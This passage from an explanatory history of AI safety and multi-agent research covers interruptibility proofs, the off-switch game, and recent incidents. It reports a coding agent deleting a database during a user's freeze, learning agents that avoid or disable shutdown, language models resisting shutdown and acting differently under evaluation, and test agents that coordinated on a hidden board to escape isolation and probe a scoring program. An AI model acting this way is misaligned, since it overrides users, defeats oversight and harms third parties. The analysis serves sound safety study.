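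The office model also treated any answer from the user as correct. If a user asked for a fifteen-minute delay, Friday acted as if the user would arrive fifteen minutes late. This is reasonable when people are reporting their own plans. Tambe's group later worked on DEFACTO, a system for simulated disaster rescue in which a person could direct a team of agents. Following the person's input in that system could make the team perform worse.

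In the notation used for the Elves, a human decision can have a lower *EQ* than the agents' own. Friday's designers could treat transferring control to the user as the cautious choice, with delay as its main drawback, but it is not cautious for a rescue agent to defer to a mistaken commander. Yet if agents may overrule people whenever they estimate that their own decision is better, the arrangement depends on the accuracy of those estimates, and the first version of Friday had judged badly.

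### An agent that could have waited

Replit's coding agent also made a decision that its user had reserved for himself when it deleted Jason Lemkin's database. Lemkin had ordered a code freeze, which in the Elves' notation would be H with no time limit, meaning that the decision stays with the human however long he takes.

Waiting would have done little harm in this case, because work can stop during a freeze. Suppose Lemkin's decision is worth 10, a wrong deletion is worth −100, and each minute of delay subtracts 0.1. If he takes eight hours to reply, the result is 10 − 48 = −38, which is still far better than deleting the data. An agent with even roughly correct values for these outcomes would have asked and kept waiting.

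Those costs are harder to specify for a coding agent, which can write new commands, than they were for Friday, which had only a short list of actions. The developer can instead require the agent to get approval for every change to a live database, much as some of the Elves' users forbade all actions except asking.

The developer must also decide what happens if the user never replies. If the request counts as approved after five minutes, the agent is following H(5)A again and can repeat the failure that cancelled Pynadath's research meeting. A request to approve a database deletion can expire, leaving the data intact. Friday had no equally safe default, because doing nothing left the other attendees waiting.

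## Interrupting agents that learn from one another

Some agents wait for a person's approval before acting, but often a person has to stop an agent that is already acting. Shoch and Hupp could halt their worms with a single packet, and doing so repeatedly did not change how the worms behaved the next time. An agent that learns is harder to stop repeatedly, because it may learn to avoid the situations in which people stop it.

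### A robot that learns to stay indoors

A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that can either sort boxes indoors or fetch boxes from outside. Fetching is more important, so it earns a higher reward. But it rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. Suppose sorting a box earns 0.6 and fetching one earns 1. If half the trips end in a shutdown that earns nothing, a trip earns 0.5 on average, so a robot that can't tell in advance whether it will rain learns to stay indoors.

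Orseau and Armstrong cite Stephen Omohundro (2008) and Nick Bostrom (2014) for the earlier concern that a superintelligent agent may resist shutdown because it would lose reward. In 2015 Armstrong had proposed giving an agent extra reward to cancel out the effect of an interruption. Shoch and Hupp, Weld and Etzioni, and the Elves' developers had traced loss of control to something wrong or missing, such as a corrupted copy of a worm, a constraint that nobody had listed, or a time limit that forced Friday to act. In the warehouse, by contrast, the reward suits the task, the shutdown works, and the learning method does what it was designed to do. Being stopped lowers the robot's reward, so it has an incentive to avoid control even though nobody wants it to. Tennenholtz had asked whether agents would have a reason to break a social law, but he was thinking of agents with different designers.

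An agent may also learn to disable the switch. Leike and colleagues built a small grid world in which the direct route to a goal crosses a square where the agent has a 50 per cent chance of being stopped until the episode ends. A longer route passes a button that prevents this interruption. The agent gains 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each step, up to a limit of 100 steps. Suppose, for illustration, that the direct route takes 10 steps and the detour 16. The direct route is then worth 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × (−100) = −30 points on average, and the detour is worth 34. An agent that only maximizes reward will press the button, even if it has no information about the button's purpose.

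One remedy is to turn off learning while the agent is stopped. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) points out that this may amount to ending the trial, in which case the agent still collects less reward whenever someone stops it. The paper instead proposes letting the agent continue in a simulation during the interruption.

### Safe interruptibility for one agent

Orseau and Armstrong made interruption a temporary change in the agent's behaviour and not a feature of its surroundings. When someone presses the button, an interruption policy takes over from the agent's own policy, for example by making a robot stop or step back from a cliff. In state *s*, the agent then takes action *a* with probability

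θ*I*(*s*)πᵢₙₜ(*a*|*s*) + [1 − θ*I*(*s*)]π(*a*|*s*).

Here π is the agent's own policy and πᵢₙₜ is the interruption policy. *I*(*s*) is 1 if someone has called for an interruption and 0 otherwise, and θ is the probability that the agent responds to the call. θ must rise towards 1 over time, but it cannot start at 1 because an agent that is always stopped at the same point never finds out what lies beyond it.

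An agent is safely interruptible if, for any pattern of interruptions and any interruption policy, some such schedule for θ lets the agent's own policy become as good as the best possible policy for acting without further interruption. The agent still obeys interruptions, but learns the task as if they did not occur.

A practical drawback of the schedule is that θ rises slowly. In one schedule that Orseau and Armstrong proved to work, θ = 1 − *c*/log *t*, where *t* is the number of steps so far and *c* is a constant between 0 and 1. With *c* = 1, the agent ignores about one call in seven after 1,000 steps and one in fourteen after a million. A smaller *c* makes the button more reliable but gives the agent fewer chances to explore. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether θ could rise faster.

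Q-learning, the method IBM's pricing agents used, is safely interruptible as long as the agent keeps exploring. A similar method called Sarsa is not. Both store an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the total reward that follows from taking action *a* in state *s*, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ. After each step, which earns *r* and leads to state *s*′, they move the estimate towards a new target:

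- Q-learning: *r* + γ × the highest *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) of any action *a*′
- Sarsa: *r* + γ × *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) for the action *a*′ that the agent actually takes next

If a person imposes the next action, Sarsa includes it in the estimate and Q-learning does not. In an example from Orseau and Armstrong, an agent in a hall can do a job worth 0.9 and stay there, or a job worth 1 that takes it to a workshop. Every later job is also worth 1, unless a person interrupts the agent in the workshop, in which case the imposed action earns 0. With γ = 0.5, going to the workshop is worth 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 without interruptions, and staying in the hall is worth 1.8.

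Now suppose a person interrupts half the visits to the workshop. The imposed action earns nothing immediately and at most 2 from the next step on, discounted by half, so it is worth at most 1. Sarsa's estimate for going to the workshop therefore averages at most 1 + 0.5 × (0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1) = 1.75. That is less than 1.8, so the agent stays in the hall, where nobody interrupts it. Q-learning uses the value of the best action in the workshop, so its estimate stays at 2.

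Sarsa needs only a small change. In Orseau and Armstrong's version, Safe Sarsa, the update uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy, even if a person has imposed a different action.

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended the result for Q-learning to any system that changes an agent's chosen actions. One disadvantage they found is that an agent that ignores such changes will also ignore damage to its own motors, and so will not learn to avoid it. Other methods, such as evolution strategies, try out whole policies and keep those that collect the most reward. Interruptions affect that reward, so agents trained this way have an incentive to avoid being interrupted.

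The guarantee also depends on how the interruption works. In Leike and colleagues' grid world, the interruption holds the agent in its square whatever action it chooses. This makes the interruption part of the environment, so the proof for Q-learning does not apply.

### Two cars on a narrow road

When several agents learn together, one agent can learn from interruptions to another. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two self-driving cars on a road too narrow for overtaking, with Adam in the front car and Bob in the one behind. Each car earns reward for travelling fast and loses reward for getting too close to the car ahead. Adam occasionally takes over and brakes, but never when Bob's car is close behind, because he fears a collision. Bob never intervenes.

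Suppose Bob's car receives a reward of 10 a minute at full speed and 6 when Adam brakes, and loses 1 for following too closely. If Adam brakes half the time when there is a safe gap and never when Bob's car is too close, keeping the gap earns 8 on average and closing it earns 9, so Bob's car learns to drive too close. Without any braking, keeping the gap would have earned 10, and the car would have stayed back.

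Adam's brakes still work, but he is now afraid to use them. If it snows and his car is going too fast for the next bend, he cannot safely slow down. Giving each car a learning method that is safely interruptible on its own would not prevent this, because nobody ever interrupts Bob's car, and its learning method treats Adam's braking like any other event on the road.

Orseau and Armstrong's definition does not carry over easily either. It compares what an agent learns with the best possible policy, but the best policy for one car depends on what the other does, and agents that learn together may never settle down. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore defined dynamic safe interruptibility by two conditions on the learning process. For any pattern of interruptions and any interruption policies:

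1. There must be a schedule on which θ rises to 1 and the agents still try every action in every state infinitely often.
2. Given the agents' current estimates **Q**ₜ, the state and the action, the next estimate must not depend on the interruption rate: P(*Q*ₜ₊₁ | **Q**ₜ, *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, θ) = P(*Q*ₜ₊₁ | **Q**ₜ, *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ).

This is weaker than the definition for a single agent, because the second condition protects each step of learning but not the final result. Interruptions may still make some situations more common than others, which may steer the agents towards one stable arrangement if several are possible.

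The first condition can be demanding too. Under one schedule that El Mhamdi and colleagues proved sufficient, each agent could still choose actions at random one time in fourteen after a million steps, which would be unacceptable in a car on a real road. They designed the schedule for the worst case, in which someone tries to interrupt every agent at every step, and expected faster schedules to work in practice.

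### What each agent can observe

Whether agents meet the second condition depends on what they can observe. Joint action learners see what every agent did and keep a separate estimate for each combination of actions. Independent learners keep estimates only for their own actions.

El Mhamdi and colleagues show the difference with a game in which agents *a* and *b* each choose 0 or 1 and both earn 1 if their choices match. Interruptions force *a* to choose 0 and *b* to choose 1. Suppose *b* currently prefers 1 but chooses at random a fifth of the time in order to explore. Without interruptions, *b* chooses 0 a tenth of the time, so *a* earns 0.1 on average from choosing 0. If interruptions take effect 90 per cent of the time, *b* chooses 0 one time in a hundred, and *a*'s average falls to 0.01. An independent learner therefore gets a different value for the same action depending on how often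 people interrupt *b*.

A joint action learner records that "both choose 0" earns 1 and that "*a* chooses 0, *b* chooses 1" earns nothing. Interruptions change how often each combination occurs but not what it earns. Joint action learners that use Q-learning therefore meet both conditions if they explore enough. However, they need a much larger table of estimates. With ten cars and five possible actions each, a joint action learner needs 5¹⁰, or almost 10 million, entries for every state, whereas an independent learner needs five.

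Independent learners can meet the conditions if every agent receives a signal at the end of each step showing whether any agent was interrupted, and discards the steps with interruptions. In the game, the remaining steps again give *a* an average of 0.1, however often people interrupt *b*. In the car example, Bob's car would discard the minutes in which Adam braked. It would then compare 10 for keeping the gap with 9 for closing it, and stay back.

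Orseau and Armstrong warned that removing interrupted experience could bias learning. If a system discarded every step that ended with a car sliding on ice, the car would learn that fast driving never leads to a slide. El Mhamdi and colleagues proved that their method avoids this bias, because in their model an interruption depends on the state before the agents act and not on the outcome. Real passengers often brake because of what has just happened, so a designer would have to record the interruption at the right step. Cars from different manufacturers would also need to share the interruption signal and rely on it.

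The proof by El Mhamdi and colleagues assumes that there are a limited number of states, that every agent can observe them fully, and that estimates are stored in a table. Most large learning systems use neural networks, which the group left for future work because a network might learn too much from the situations into which interruptions push it. Alexandre Maurer made a much broader claim in *How can humans keep the upper hand on artificial intelligence?*, a press article from EPFL, where the group worked. He said the method would work even with the Terminator, however complicated the system was.

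### Agents that plan around the switch

These results concern what an agent learns from being interrupted. Orseau and Armstrong showed that even an idealised planner, too powerful for any real computer to run, can be made safely interruptible, but that planner chooses its actions as if nobody will interrupt it. They also proved that a policy that maximises reward while taking interruptions into account is not safely interruptible in general. In the hall and workshop example, an agent that knows it will be stopped in half its visits can calculate the 1.75 in advance and stay in the hall without ever having been interrupted.

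People don't always want agents to ignore interruptions. If a warehouse shuts its robots down at two every morning, each robot should put down its load beforehand. Orseau and Armstrong thought such scheduled interruptions might need a completely different solution.

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when an agent that does take the switch into account would leave it alone. In their game, the robot's goal is to do what is best for a human, but it is uncertain how much its plan is worth to her. It can carry out the plan at once, bypassing the switch, propose the plan and let her decide whether to switch the robot off, or switch itself off. Suppose the plan has a 0.7 probability of being worth 10 to her and a 0.3 probability of being worth −20, and she knows which.

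| Robot's choice | Plan is good | Plan is bad | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −20 | 1 |
| Propose the plan and leave the switch working | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot should leave the switch working because the human will use it only when the plan is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the human is rational, deferring is never worse than the alternatives and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad. The Elves calculated when to transfer control to a user in a similar way, but here the calculation also gives the robot a reason not to disable the switch.

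The result weakens if the human makes mistakes. If she chooses wrongly one time in five, proposing the plan is worth 0.8 × 7 − 0.2 × 6 = 4.4, which is still better than acting at once. But if the robot is 95 per cent sure that the plan is good, acting at once is worth 8.5 and proposing it only 7.4, so the robot should bypass her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that this is sometimes right. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone should not offer the child an off switch. But a wrongly confident robot would use the same calculation to overrule a competent adult. Designers cannot solve this by making robots as uncertain as possible, because a very uncertain robot is of little use.

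Orseau and Armstrong want the agent to learn nothing from being stopped, whereas Hadfield-Menell and colleagues want it to treat being stopped as evidence that its plan was bad. That evidence gives their robot a reason to keep its off switch, and it would have no such reason if people pressed the switch at random. They also warn that a robot with another source of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

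*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that the game assumes a robot already trying to serve the human, and building such a robot is a difficult open problem. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) drops that assumption and proves that, across a broad class of problems, maximising a single reward cannot guarantee everything researchers want from an agent that accepts correction. It proposes separate rewards in strict order of priority, with safety ahead of the task. Weld and Etzioni had similarly put their `dont-disturb` constraints ahead of the user's orders.

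In tests in 2025 and 2026, some language models resisted shutdown in some situations, although *ShutdownMod* (2026) cites evidence that models can behave differently when they detect an evaluation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to build stop mechanisms that work outside the agent's reasoning and that the agent cannot tamper with. Such mechanisms would help against an agent that plans to disable its switch, but they would not have helped Adam, because Bob's car never tampered with Adam's brakes.

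## Whether safety became a field of its own, and what later researchers took from it

By 2016, when Orseau and Armstrong published their work on interruption, many people called this subject AI safety. Agent researchers had held their own workshops on it a decade earlier, titled Safety and Security in Multiagent Systems.

### Three years of workshops

The workshops met from 2004 to 2006. *Safety and Security in Multiagent Systems* (Barley, Mouratidis and colleagues, 2009) followed, with 23 papers under five headings. Two of its six editors had already worked on controlling agents. Paul Scerri had worked on the Electric Elves, and Diana Spears, under the name Diana Gordon, had worked on the learning rovers.

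| Group of papers | Some of the subjects |
|---|---|
| Methods for building high-assurance systems | Safe coordination, guardian agents in medicine, simulations that test a safety policy |
| Preventing harm and failures, and responding to them | Plans that avoid fatal states, anomalies in a space experiment, making up for actions that went wrong |
| Predictability and unpredictability | Model checking of uncertain agents, random behaviour as a security measure |
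| People working with agents | Adjustable autonomy, several people commanding one life-support agent, dangers in simulated rescues |
| Self-protection | Agents in defence, privacy in mobile commerce, protection modelled on biology |

The papers touch on all four concerns that agent researchers had raised separately: harm done while following instructions, loss of control, failed coordination and misplaced reliance. But the book also covers subjects like biometric pattern recognition and mobile commerce, which belong to ordinary computer security. The contributors therefore had different ideas of safety. Some wanted to protect a patient or a spacecraft from an agent's mistakes, while others wanted to protect an agent and its owner from attackers.

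These aims can require opposite designs. Suppose a robot guards four doors. If it follows a fixed route, an intruder who has watched it can always choose a door it has just left. If it picks a door at random each time, the intruder has a one-in-four chance of meeting it at any door he tries. But the people who work in the building can't predict where the robot will be either, so a fixed route would be safer for them.

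The book's group of papers on harm and failures begins with Weld and Etzioni's paper on the First Law of Robotics, published ten years before the first workshop. The editors presumably saw it as a starting point for the subject.

According to the description published with the book, the workshops "took place from 2004-2006", which suggests that the series had ended before 2009. One plausible reason is that participants could present their work elsewhere. Researchers on norms had their own meetings by then, and specialists in security and model checking could present to people who used the same methods. At a safety workshop, a designer of medical agents and an expert on model checking shared an interest in safety but used few of the same techniques.

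Later evidence also suggests that safety did not become a separate branch of agent research. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) lists eight areas into which multi-agent research had expanded over the previous two decades, including norms, learning, joint decision-making and robotics. Safety is not among them, although the list is only a selection. Researchers continued to study safety problems, mostly under other names, and some of the listed areas, especially norms, include a good deal of work on control.

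### What three later papers cite

Safety researchers could still have used this work, whatever its authors called it. The references in three later papers give some indication of whether they did, but three papers cannot represent a whole field.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, from 2016, describes five ways a machine-learning system can cause an accident. The system may have harmful side effects, or earn a high score in a way its designer did not intend (reward hacking). People may not be able to check its work often enough. It may try something dangerous while learning, or encounter conditions unlike those in its training.

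Of the paper's 170 references, only Weld and Etzioni's comes from 1990s research on software agents. The paper cites it as an earlier call for work on safety and notes that it deals mainly with classical planning. The paper also cites Tennenholtz, but for a learning algorithm called R-max, not for social laws. A section on related communities covers engineers who had formally verified an aircraft collision avoidance system and people concerned about superintelligence, but does not mention multi-agent research.

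Older work would have been relevant in at least two places. Under the heading "Multi-Agent Approaches", the paper suggests that an agent should understand the interests of everyone it affects and avoid harming them. The three works it cites there all date from 2016. One of its own suggestions is to train an agent so that an observer can easily infer the agent's goal from its actions. Kaminka and Tambe had already built agents that inferred their teammates' plans from their actions, and had worked out when such inferences were reliable.

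The paper also suggests that a system in unfamiliar conditions could ask a person for information, but warns that there may not be time. This problem had come up in the Electric Elves project in 2000, and its developers had calculated how long an agent should wait for an answer before acting. The paper instead refers readers to mathematical methods for choosing cautious actions under uncertainty.

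The researchers may have known about the older work and thought it of little use. The paper points out that formal verification is often not feasible for modern machine learning, and the same objection applies to Gordon's rovers, whose plans had two or three states each.

Dafoe and colleagues drew on agent research much more heavily.

| Older work | What Dafoe and colleagues cite it for |
|---|---|
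| The Contract Net (1980) | Protocols that determine which messages agents may send when they negotiate |
| Norman (1994) | Cooperation between people and machines |
| Shoham and Tennenholtz (1992 and 1995) | Restrictions fixed in advance, which reduce negotiation and conflict |
| Castelfranchi and Falcone (1998) | The importance of trust for cooperation |
| Jennings, Sycara and Wooldridge (1998) | Slow progress in some areas because the problems are complex |
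| Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2007) | Finding the agents on which an objective depends, and dealing with disobedience |

But Dafoe and colleagues write mainly about cooperation, not safety. They distinguish "vertical" problems, in which a machine should do what a particular person wants, from "horizontal" ones, in which several parties have interests that count. They treat the alignment and control of AI as vertical problems, largely outside their subject. They therefore present social laws and trust as ways to help agents cooperate, although a rule that prevents two robots from colliding is also a safety measure.

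They also partly explain why machine-learning researchers took little interest in norms. They used keywords to classify multi-agent papers roughly by whether the agents' interests conflicted. In machine learning and reinforcement learning, about 10 to 15 per cent of citations to multi-agent papers went to work on pure conflict, such as chess, compared with 4 per cent in other multi-agent research and 2 per cent in economics. Chess players have nothing to gain by cooperating, so a researcher who builds a chess program has no use for social laws. But even in machine learning, most of the citations went to other work, so this can't be the whole explanation.

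Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) address safety among many agents in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, and note that most other surveys of AI risk concentrate on individual systems. They divide failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, and one of their case studies concerns pricing algorithms at German petrol stations. Their risk factors include destabilising dynamics, which Huberman and Hogg had studied in 1988. They cite a 2006 paper by Mogul as related work on failures specific to multi-agent settings, but note that it was not about advanced AI. They also recommend a 2020 research agenda by Clifton on cooperation and conflict.

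Some recent work on collusion refers to the older literature. *Colosseum* (2026), which is about auditing collusion among cooperative agents, cites the 1998 roadmap by Jennings and colleagues. It also cites Terrarium, a project that studies safety, privacy and security using a blackboard, a shared store where programs post partial results for others to use. AI researchers had built blackboard systems in the 1970s. Terrarium took this old design as its starting point, which is stronger evidence of influence than a citation, since a citation shows only that researchers knew of a work.

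### The complaint about repeated work

Several agent researchers think the builders of language-model agents know too little about this history. In *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark*, La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2025), including Wooldridge and Luck, warn that the new field may slow down by returning to problems that multi-agent researchers have already addressed.

La Malfa and colleagues' most persuasive example is timing. If one agent sends data to another at irregular intervals, a new batch may arrive before the second agent has finished with the last one and cause an error. The standard solutions are to store the new batch or to tell the sender to wait. They found only 22 works on language-model agents that explicitly dealt with agents acting at unpredictable times, whereas an online list of articles on such systems has more than 1,400 entries. In most systems the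 agents take turns or work side by side without interacting in this way. Designers who let agents act at any time will have to deal with the kind of error that stopped NASA's Remote Agent.

La Malfa and colleagues also object to agents communicating in ordinary language. In their example, "a car is coming" may be information or a warning to get out of the way. Agent languages of the 1990s, such as KQML, labelled each message with its purpose, so the receiver did not have to guess whether it was a statement or a request. The label makes a message easier to check but does not guarantee that its content is true.

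A third criticism is that researchers rarely define a clear way to measure behaviour that emerges when many agents interact. La Malfa and colleagues examined more than 60 papers that mentioned such behaviour and found that only a few did so. Most just described the most striking things the agents did. This matters for safety because developers cannot set up an alert for a dangerous pattern of group behaviour until they have decided how to measure it.

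In their 2025 retrospective, Wooldridge and colleagues called the new wave of agents "largely uninformed by decades of previous experience". They criticised the habit of putting one coordinating agent in charge of all the others, because the whole system fails if the coordinator does. They also complained that most new frameworks give agents no way to learn which other agents are trustworthy.

These criticisms come partly from a competitor, since the retrospective presents Fetch.ai's own platform as the remedy. The two papers also do not support the complaint independently, because Wooldridge and Emanuele La Malfa worked on both. Parts of the platform resemble earlier work. Agents in its directory must renew their entries regularly to show that they are still available, which serves the same purpose as the checks Klein and Dellarocas's sentinels made on running agents. Agents also pay to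 register, which makes it expensive for an attacker to create thousands of false identities. Telescript had charged its agents for resources for a similar reason.

Wooldridge (2026) sounded more hopeful the following year. In *Rethinking Multi-agent Systems in the Era of LLMs*, the abstract of his keynote at the AAMAS conference that May, he wrote that language models had given "new life to our old dream". His example was DeepMind's co-Scientist, which he said had exactly the structure researchers had imagined decades earlier. He asked what lessons the older research could offer, but did not accuse anyone of ignoring it. He also noted the rapid spread of two standards, MCP for connecting agents to tools and A2A for connecting them to one another. With these standards, developers have begun to supply some of the common protocols that the critics wanted.

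Builders of new agents also had good reasons not to start from the old methods. *Multi-Agent Systems*, a 2026 survey by Wang, Gong and colleagues (not the American Academy essay of the same name), explains that classical model-based methods usually assume clear objectives and a system that designers can describe. Under those conditions, researchers can prove that a system will be stable. Weld and Etzioni's planner needed a list of everything each command changes, and the electronic fish market accepted only messages in a fixed format. Neither could handle a request such as "sort out my travel for next week". Wooldridge and colleagues acknowledge that language models make such preferences much easier to express.

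They also accept some of the blame for the neglect of their field. Too many early platforms were academic tools that did not suit the way software developers worked, so developers ignored them. That happened well before language models, and better reading lists would not have prevented it.

La Malfa and colleagues raise several objections to their own position. Large AI companies recommend simple designs in which a coordinator directs agents through a fixed workflow, and most practical tasks may need nothing more. If the agents always take turns, one agent's message can't arrive while another is halfway through a job. Researchers have also reduced the amount of text that agents exchange, in one case by 28 to 73 per cent, while still using ordinary language. La Malfa and colleagues reply that this reduction required expensive training that did not carry over to other tasks.

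The complaint is strongest where a solution does not depend on how an agent reasons. A lock that prevents two agents from changing a file at the same time works whether the agents run on 1990s planning software or on a language model. So do deadlines and directories that remove agents once they stop running. The complaint is weaker for side effects and for judging what a user really wants. Older researchers had defined those problems carefully but had not solved them outside small worlds they could describe completely. Wang and colleagues see the two approaches as complementary, and would use language models to interpret and reason about requests and classical methods for reliable low-level control.

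### The attack on Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 provides a test of what the older research could have contributed. Agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, August 2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out.

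METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated how the agents had worked together. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), it reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

Agent researchers had long known how easily a shared store connects many programs, because blackboard systems depend on one. Wooldridge and Jennings had also warned in 1998 that the number of possible channels grows much faster than the number of agents. 1,200 agents form 719,400 pairs, but if every agent can read and write in one shared place, 1,200 connections link them all. Blocking direct messages is therefore not enough to isolate agents, and designers also have to consider every place where one agent can leave something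 that another can read.

The fish market's governors and the KAoS policy services both checked an agent's messages from outside the agent. In an evaluation that required complete isolation, such a checker would have needed only to block every message to another agent, regardless of content. The difficulty is making sure that all communication passes through the checker. Buyers in the fish market could evade their governors by making an agreement elsewhere, and OpenAI was testing its agents on their ability to get past security measures.

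Most research on teamwork had the opposite aim. Tambe wanted his pilots to share what they discovered and to replace lost members, and he assumed that the team's goal was acceptable. If a team has a harmful goal, the same abilities make it more dangerous. Dafoe and colleagues had warned in 2020 that agents that are better at cooperating may do more harm to people outside the group. They gave the example of criminals who use cryptocurrencies and reputation systems to trade with one another.

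The agents' apparent aim is the subject of a different line of research. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had described agents that interfere with whatever calculates their reward, and suggested using a sandbox to keep them away from it. It also warned that careful engineering would not catch every bug. But it discussed reward hacking mostly as a single-agent problem, and older work on groups of agents contained little about attacks on scoring systems, so a researcher trying to anticipate the incident would have needed both lines of research.

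The scale of the incident is also relevant to Ågotnes and colleagues' work on disobedience. A safety measure that depended on the agents' compliance would have had to work even when about 700 of the 1,200 agents disobeyed. Asking the agents not to communicate would therefore have been a poor substitute for making communication impossible.

Knowing this literature would probably not have prevented the break-in by itself. The evaluation's designers already intended to isolate the agents, and the older papers do not explain how to build a sandbox that a skilled attacker cannot escape. They might have helped more with detection. Shoch and Hupp's worm watcher monitored the whole network and could stop a worm that grew past a set limit. The agents were not supposed to exchange messages, so their limit would have been zero, and a monitor with access to the board could have raised an alarm at the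 first post.
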